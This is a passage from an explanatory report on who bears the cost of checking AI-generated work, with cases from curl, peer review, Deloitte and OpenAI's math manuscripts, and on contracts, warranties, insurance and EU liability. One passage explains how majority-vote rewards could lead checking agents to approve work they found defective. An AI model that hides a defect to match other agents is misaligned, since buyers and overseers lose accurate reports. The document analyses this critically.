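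Most of the reports described real problems, but the scanner greatly overrated their importance. Many suggested a fix, though people usually had to work out the right one themselves. Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

The maintainers have borne most of the burden of checking throughout. Paying customers still received support during the July pause, but no worried company signed a new contract. People still assess every report, and Stenberg thinks review bots are not good enough to replace human code reviewers. Most of the agents in this case have worked for the people sending reports. They have made curl safer, since by mid-November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the bounty had brought in over six years.

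Other projects face the same pressure from code contributions. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-made ones became common, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. If they suspected such a submission, 56% would ask the contributor to show an understanding of the change, 30% would have software screen it first, and 13% would close it if it looked like unedited AI output. Only 18 of the 200 people who described a change in their habits mentioned using AI to sort or review incoming work.

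Projects seem to be harsher than these answers suggest. The survey cites a study in which closing submissions quickly was the most common countermeasure in projects' AI policies. It also cites Afroz and colleagues, who found that projects merged the work of one-time contributors about 18% less often than they otherwise would have. Respondents may have wanted to sound welcoming, or overloaded projects may be adopting rules that individual reviewers wouldn't choose.

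### Scientific publishing: AI reviews at conferences

In his essay on unequal producers and checkers, Monperrus warns that AI can draft a paper in minutes, while two or three volunteers need hours to review it. He gives no figures, but submissions to the NeurIPS main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 15,671 in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025. Much of that increase came before agents could write a credible paper, so AI explains only part of it.

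Volunteers do most of the reviewing, and many of them are also authors. Conferences have begun to test whether agents can help. At ICLR 2025, another large AI conference, an agent read people's reviews and privately suggested how to make vague or mistaken comments more useful. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment covering about 20,000 of these reviews. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were 80 words longer on average, and blinded assessors found them more informative. The suggestions did not shorten the queue of papers awaiting review, because a person still had to write each review and then read the agent's advice.

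The organisers of the AAAI-26 conference, held in January 2026, had an agent write reviews. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review got one AI review, labelled as such and without a score, in addition to its human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system produced all of the AI reviews in less than a day. Authors and reviewers who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews to human ones on technical accuracy, among other things. But a survey can't measure how many errors the AI reviews missed, and people still had to review the papers. Whether agents could replace some of that work remains untested.

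Some reviewers have used AI without waiting for an official trial. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated, as *Nature* reported in November 2025. Detection software makes mistakes, but if the estimate is roughly right, the conference relied on agents for about a fifth of the reviews it attributed to human experts.

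### Consulting: Deloitte's refund

A client who pays for a report may still need to check it. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers, and published the report in July 2025. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Neither Deloitte's checks nor the department's had stopped these errors. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed them because the report credited a colleague of his with a book that he had never heard of and that seemed implausible. In October, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The Associated Press reported that month that, according to the department, the findings and recommendations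 hadn't changed.

Rudge, who wasn't a party to the contract, did the checking that mattered. There is no sign that the department used an agent to check the report. Even simple software that looks up every reference would probably have flagged the invented works at very little cost. An expert would have needed much longer to establish whether the genuine sources supported the report's conclusions.

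### Mathematics: 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, checking them all would take one specialist about 14 years.

OpenAI did part of the checking in advance. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, and promised to record corrections as new versions and to pay for workshops on major AI-produced results (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

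Readers got little information about how the model had worked. OpenAI summarised the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups. An independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). OpenAI consulted the panel but didn't publish the prompts, and the panel hasn't endorsed the results (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

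The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Nobody could have read more than a fraction of the set in a day, so these 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the total, don't give an estimate of the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

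People still need to check some things about a Lean proof. In September, OpenAI released one alongside a paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So a mathematician who read only the paper would have been relying on an argument that no computer had confirmed. Machine checking also can't show whether a result is new or important (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026).

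Language models have been less help to the receivers. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, and it labelled the result a serious hallucination (24tv.ua, *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, 2026). Her test doesn't show whether the manuscript or the model was wrong. An older model might reject a correct proof because the claim seems too good to be true, so a specialist would still have to read the proof.

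Specialists have therefore done most of the remaining work, and some of them object. One of Lee's colleagues found the manuscript on a favourite problem so hard to follow that he would have rejected it as a journal submission. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had e-mailed them to him. Others were enthusiastic, including the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas, who said the release began a new era.

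OpenAI handled a later result differently. In late October, it announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but it is withholding all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them. This spares everyone else the work of checking the proof for now, but they have to take the claim on trust.

### Ways of limiting what comes in

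Receivers can respond in several ways, and each can shut out honest people whom they don't yet know.

| Response | How it helps the receiver | How it can harm an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on volume | Keeps the work within review capacity | Urgent or unusually good work waits with the rest |
| Fees or deposits | Makes weak submissions unprofitable | People with little money or confidence stay away |
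| Identity and reputation | Lets the receiver favour proven senders | Nobody has a record at the start |
| Disclosure of AI use | Helps reviewers decide what to examine | Those who answer truthfully face more suspicion |
| Proof supplied with the work | Moves some of the checking to the sender | Producing it may take skills or tools the sender lacks |
| Automated first screening | Removes obvious junk cheaply | A wrong rejection may never reach a person |

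Asking for proof most directly addresses the shift of work from reporters to maintainers. Stenberg advises people who report vulnerabilities to include a script that triggers the problem and, if possible, a fix. Maintainers need the script anyway, so they have to write it if the reporter doesn't. He also wants a person to write a short opening paragraph, because a reporter who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences doesn't understand it well enough to report it. Newcomers can usually do this if they write in a language they know well.

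When a sender supplies proof with the work, the receiver has less to check but still has to check something. The reports from Anthropic's scanner came with scripts that demonstrated the problem, yet maintainers had to judge whether any real user would ever run into it. Mathematicians still had to work out how the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes related to the paper. In both cases, the sender had already used a machine to answer the question it could answer, and the receiver had to judge how much the result mattered.

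Disclosure rules are common in AI policies but weak. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a survey of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, 118 of which had an AI policy, and about half of those policies required disclosure. But contributors have a reason not to disclose AI use, because the survey's respondents were less willing to accept AI-made changes without an explanation, even for documentation (67%, compared with 85% for human-written changes). The question about AI-made changes put more emphasis on human explanation, which may account for some of the difference. A project that wants truthful answers should not treat disclosed AI use as a reason for rejection.

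Filtering by reputation reduces the number of strangers' submissions a receiver has to read, but it can be very unfair. At least one of the mathematicians who read OpenAI's manuscripts would have deleted them if they had come from an unknown sender, although a stranger's proof could have been just as good. The survey's respondents put more weight on how people behave during review. For newcomers' AI-made changes, 82% said a professional response to initial feedback was highly influential, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile. Newcomers can therefore improve their chances by responding well, but only if a reviewer has time to give that first feedback.

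Limits on volume are more reliable because they don't require the receiver to judge anybody. Some respondents proposed capping the number of AI-made pull requests that one contributor can have open at once. Where accounts are free, a sender can evade the cap by creating more accounts, just as curl's banned reporters could. Pausing all submissions can't be evaded, but it lets no one contribute.

Fees can be designed to spare newcomers. The AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 set a fee of $100 per paper but waived it if none of the authors had another submission, so only groups sending several papers have to decide which are worth the money. Careful senders would get a refundable deposit back, but they would need the money upfront. Neither a fee nor a deposit suits curl very well, since someone who has found a dangerous flaw might keep it to themselves, or sell it, rather than pay to report it.

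If a receiver uses an agent to screen submissions, it should have people read a random sample of what the agent rejects. Otherwise it won't know how many good submissions it is turning away, because a rejected newcomer is unlikely to complain and may not come back. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study in which about 30% of people whose contributions a project hadn't accepted said the experience had discouraged them.

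## Agreeing who checks, who proves it and who pays

When one organisation hires another, they can agree in advance who checks the work, what evidence comes with it and who pays for a missed defect. This gets harder when the supplier subcontracts part of the job. Suppose the online shop hires a web agency to rebuild its checkout. The agency's agent writes most of the code but hires another company's agent to write the part that calculates delivery charges. The agency has contracts with both the shop and the other company, but the shop has no contract with that company and may not know it is involved.

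### How checks and liability travel along the chain

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose rules for such chains in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). The paper presents a design for future systems, not one already in use.

Under their rules, each party checks its direct supplier. When C's agent delivers the delivery-charge code, B's agent checks it against the specification B gave C. If the code passes, B signs an attestation, a statement of which task C completed, when, and to what specification. B then builds the code into the checkout and sends A the finished work with all the attestations. A checks the parts B made and uses the attestations to check that B verified C's part. A doesn't have to test C's code, but it does have to trust B's ability to check it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could certify B's checking process.

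Each company is liable to the one that hired it. If the delivery code loses A £10,000, A claims the money from B, which is liable even if C was at fault. B then claims from C. If their contract caps C's liability at £2,000, B bears the other £8,000. If both B and C have gone out of business, A bears the whole loss, so A has a stake in C's finances even though it didn't choose C.

A digital signature shows who signed an attestation and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signer ran the check properly, or at all. The work can also be wrong even when every attestation is honest. If A doesn't say whether its £50 threshold for free shipping applies before or after discounts, C's agent may guess wrong and B's agent may approve the guess. Every statement in the chain is then true, but the checkout doesn't do what A meant. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to stop and ask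 when a request is ambiguous, instead of passing it on.

They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a long chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the start for new authority. Another rule is that nobody should delegate a task until someone can verify the result. If a task is too subjective or costly to verify, the agent should split it into smaller ones. Splitting works for delivery charges, but "a checkout that customers find easy" may not divide into parts that anyone can test.

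### What escrow, proofs and votes establish

With escrow, a neutral party or a program holds A's payment until A, or a checker A has authorised, approves the work. In the version Tomašev and colleagues describe, B also deposits a bond. The work counts as successful unless A challenges it within a set period by depositing a matching bond. If the two can't settle the dispute automatically, a panel of human experts or agents decides who gets the money.

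Escrow shows that the money exists, but not whether the work is good. Someone still has to find any defect before the dispute period ends. If that period is 30 days and the delivery code doesn't fail until the Christmas sale, after the period has ended, B keeps its payment and only gets a lower reputation score.

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. With a zero-knowledge proof, the receiver can confirm this without seeing the underlying data, so C could prove a calculation based on confidential prices. But the proof doesn't show that the program was the right one or that the input was true. If the program contains last year's delivery rates, the proof shows only that it applied those rates correctly.

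Tomašev and colleagues also suggest having several agents judge the work and rewarding those that give the majority answer. This can discourage an agent from reporting a defect that the others are likely to miss. Suppose one of three agents finds a defect that each of the others has an independent 30% chance of finding. If it reports the defect, it has a 51% chance of being in the majority (1 − 0.7²). If it approves the work, it has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²). The agents are therefore rewarded for giving the answer they expect from each other, even if they found something different. Paying for any defect that a person can reproduce would avoid this problem.

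Proofs and votes add delay and computing costs, so Tomašev and colleagues expect routine work to be checked with cheaper, weaker methods. They worry that suppliers will skip checks to undercut each other, and propose making some checks mandatory, such as those on financial transactions and health data.

### How large a warranty has to be

A warranty gives the supplier a reason to check before delivery, but only if it must pay enough for each defect that escapes. Suppose 3% of supplier B's deliverables are defective, and B can run a check that costs 10 per item and catches 70% of defects. For every 1,000 items, the check costs 10,000 and reduces the number of escaped defects from 30 to 9. The check therefore saves B money only if B must pay more than about 476 for each escaped defect.

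| Payment per escaped defect | Saving per item | Cost of the check per item | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.3 | 10 | Skips the check |
| 476 | 10 | 10 | Breaks even |
| 1,000 | 21 | 10 | Runs the check |

The break-even payment is 10/0.021, or about 476. It would be higher if B also had to deal with false alarms or repair the defects it found.

B decides whether to check based on how much it expects to pay, which can be much less than the amount in the contract. A may not notice a defect, may notice it too late, or may be unable to prove that B caused it. If only 40% of escaped defects lead to a payment, a warranty of 1,000 has the same effect as a guaranteed payment of 400, and B skips the check. The check is worthwhile for B only if at least 48% of escaped defects lead to a payment.

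A could instead pay for the check directly. If an escaped defect costs A 1,000 and the warranty returns 300, the check saves A 0.021 × 700, or 14.7 per item, but leaves B 3.7 worse off. An extra fee of 8 per item would leave A 6.7 better off and B 4.3 better off. B would gain even more by taking the fee and skipping the check, so A needs evidence that B ran it. An attestation from B helps, particularly if A repeats the check on a random sample and can recover the fee when the attestation is false.

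### One check for fifty buyers

If fifty buyers use C's delivery code and each spends 10 on the same check, they spend 500 in total. If one checker runs it for 10 and signs the result, and each buyer spends 0.50 confirming the signature and the code version, the total is 35. The reinsurer Munich Re says AI suppliers often face a long trial or investigation by each new client, but it has an interest in saying so because it offers an insured performance guarantee as the remedy.

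If the code is defective, the shared check has a 30% chance of missing it, in which case all fifty buyers receive the defect. If each buyer instead runs a separate check with the same miss rate, and the checks miss defects independently, an average of 15 buyers would miss it. The average is the same in both cases, but with separate checks at least one buyer will almost certainly find the defect and can warn the others. The shared check is a single point of failure, because a stolen signing key or a checker who wants to please the supplier would affect every buyer at once.

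The buyers can keep most of the saving without depending on one checker. Three independent checks, with the results shared, would cost 55 in total and miss 2.7% of defects (0.3³). Both this figure and the advantage of fifty separate checks hold only if the checkers don't all use the same review agent.

The buyers also have to decide who pays. Suppose a more thorough check costs 100, catches 90% of defects and saves each buyer 27. It is worth 1,350 to the fifty buyers together, but none would buy it alone. Catalini and colleagues expect too little checking because whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. The supplier could pay and spread the cost across its prices, but then the checker would be working for the company it is checking.

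### When buyers can't tell whether anyone checked

Catalini and colleagues argue that unchecked work will drive out checked work if buyers can't tell the two apart. Economists call this a lemons market, after the slang for a bad used car.

Suppose an item is worth 100 to the buyer before counting any loss from defects, and a defect costs the buyer 1,000. With the rates above, an unchecked item is worth 70 on average and a checked one 91. Producing an item costs 60, and checking it costs another 10. If half the items on the market are checked and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most 80.5. At that price, suppliers who check make a profit of 10.5 per item and those who don't make 20.5. As suppliers stop checking, the price falls to 70, which leaves no profit for anyone who still checks. The market then contains only unchecked work, even though a check adds 21 of value and costs only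 10.

Catalini and colleagues expect value to move to provenance and insured outcomes, which buyers can recognise. Provenance is a reliable record of which model, tools, data and people produced the work, and they predict that buyers will pay more for work that has one. An insured outcome is a result that the seller promises to pay for if it fails. Sellers would then compete on how well they can detect failures and pay for them. Only a few large firms may have enough capital to do this, so insuring outcomes could concentrate the market.

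Their prediction depends on buyers still being unable to tell the difference. A regular customer can learn which suppliers' work fails, and a warranty can help a new customer choose. If a supplier pays 1,000 per defect under warranty, it spends 19 per item on checks and claims if it checks, and 30 on claims if it doesn't, so a supplier that checks can offer the warranty for less. A warranty works for a checkout, where defects usually appear within months, but not for a five-year strategy, where the buyer may never be able to prove that the advice was wrong.

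Catalini and colleagues cite an insured AI agent launched in February 2026 as a sign that the market is moving as they expect. But they give no prices showing that buyers pay more for provenance or that unchecked work is pushing out checked work.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Some insurers now cover AI failures. Mosaic, an insurer, and Munich Re offer AI suppliers up to €15 million for losses that standard cyber and technology policies don't usually cover (Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). The policy pays when a system misses an agreed accuracy target. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, that the target depends on the model and on the guarantee the supplier gave its customer.

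This arrangement is close to the insured outcome that Catalini and colleagues describe, but it covers the failure rate rather than each failure. If a supplier guarantees 95% accuracy on 10,000 invoices and the agent gets 96% right, the supplier has met the guarantee despite 400 errors. It owes nothing under the guarantee even if one of those errors costs the customer £50,000. A customer who needs protection against individual errors has to ask for it separately.

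Munich Re began selling insurance of this kind in 2018, with its first AI policy, but few customers bought it until more companies began to use AI, according to Banham (2022) in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*.

Other insurers are moving towards excluding AI risks. In January 2026, the organisation that writes many of the industry's standard policies introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each one removes from general liability insurance.

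| Exclusion | What it removes when generative AI causes the harm |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

For a faulty report or analysis, these exclusions may matter less than those in professional liability policies. The insurer Chubb lists losses from negligent advice under professional indemnity and technology errors-and-omissions policies. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors-and-omissions and other insurance. It excludes losses from the policyholder's own use of AI and from failing to identify AI content made by someone else. If B had such a policy and passed on C's faulty work without noticing that an agent had made it, B might have to pay A's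 claim itself.

It isn't clear how many insurers will adopt these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that she expected rapid adoption, but that some insurers might charge more for the risk instead of excluding it. She also said no leading court case had yet shown how judges would interpret the exclusions. Older policies may cover AI errors because they don't mention them. Fenwick, a law firm, compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first covered the risk without mentioning it, then excluded it and sold separate policies.

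Replacing people with agents can also leave a gap in insurance cover. Munich Re describes a bank that relied on professional indemnity insurance to protect it when valuers overvalued a property. The bank plans to replace the valuers with its own AI and is unsure whether it would still be protected. An organisation that moves work from a professional firm to an agent should therefore count any lost insurance as part of the cost.

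### What an agent's certificate covers

Independent certificates could reduce repeated checking, but the new ones apply to agents, not to individual pieces of work. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched a certification called AIUC-1 in 2025. It has more than 50 requirements and includes an annual audit and quarterly technical tests.

The insured agent that Catalini and colleagues mention comes from ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. The company obtained the first insurance policy based on the AIUC-1 certification, and the policy covers what its agents do when customers use them. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other difficult situations (Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that certified agents could get better insurance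 terms, much as cars with airbags do, which would encourage suppliers to make safer agents.

The certifier's incentives are less clear. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The supplier chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this arrangement with that of the credit rating agencies, which gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money through insurance losses. But Catalini and colleagues describe outside insurers taking on ElevenLabs' risk, so the strength of this incentive depends on how much of any loss AIUC bears.

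Even an honestly issued certificate is weak evidence that a particular piece of work is correct. An agent that resists thousands of attacks can still misread a specification. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. If the agency used a newer model to build the shop's checkout, the certificate may not cover the agent that did the work.

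### What European law settles

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the EU's rules on compensation for defective products and counts software as a product. It applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service from 9 December 2026. The EU corrected this date in May 2026 because the original text was a day out.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive. They can claim for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. The Directive therefore wouldn't compensate the shop for lost sales, or a company for losses from acting on a wrong market forecast. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

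The rules would apply if C's agent wrote faulty software for a household heater and the heater set fire to a kitchen. The householder could claim from both the heater's manufacturer and C, as the maker of the defective component, whereas under the chain of contracts A can claim only from B. Each liable company may have to pay the full amount, and no contract can take away the householder's right to claim.

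Contracts can still affect which company bears the loss in the end. A company that has paid the householder can try to recover the money from the others under national law. But a manufacturer can't recover it from a small software supplier if their contract waives that right.

The Directive also gives suppliers a reason to keep records of their checks. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. If the supplier doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective unless the supplier proves otherwise. Courts can make the same presumption when the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A supplier that can't explain what its agents built or how it was tested would struggle to answer such a claim.

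Some details depend on the country. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the Directive into national law, according to law firm Reed Smith's update *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany plans to let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but Finland doesn't plan to allow that defence.

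The Directive leaves most questions between businesses about agent-made work to their contracts and to national law. A contract should specify what counts as acceptance, how long the buyer has to report a defect, what the supplier must then do and how much it must pay. For example, "The supplier will pay £1,000 for each order the checkout charges incorrectly, if the shop reports it within 12 months" sets the payment and the reporting deadline, which "The supplier will use reasonable care" leaves open.

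### What to send and what to verify

For a small job, the first three rows may be enough. The others matter more as the possible loss grows.

| Subject | What the supplier sends | What the buyer verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The version it worked from and every assumption its agents made | The assumptions match what the buyer meant |
| Deliverable | An identifier for the exact version | The checks apply to the version received |
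| Checks | Who or what ran each one, the result, and what nobody checked | A random sample gives the same results when repeated |
| Supporting evidence | Tests, data and sources | The work also passes tests that the supplier hasn't seen |
| Subcontractors | Their names, their tasks and their attestations | The supplier checked their work and accepts liability for it |
| Warranty | The payment, the time limit and any cap | The payment the supplier can expect to make exceeds the break-even amount, and the supplier could afford it |
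| Insurance | The policy and its exclusions | It covers AI errors, including those by subcontractors |
| Certificates | The scope and the latest test results | They cover the agent and model version that did the work |
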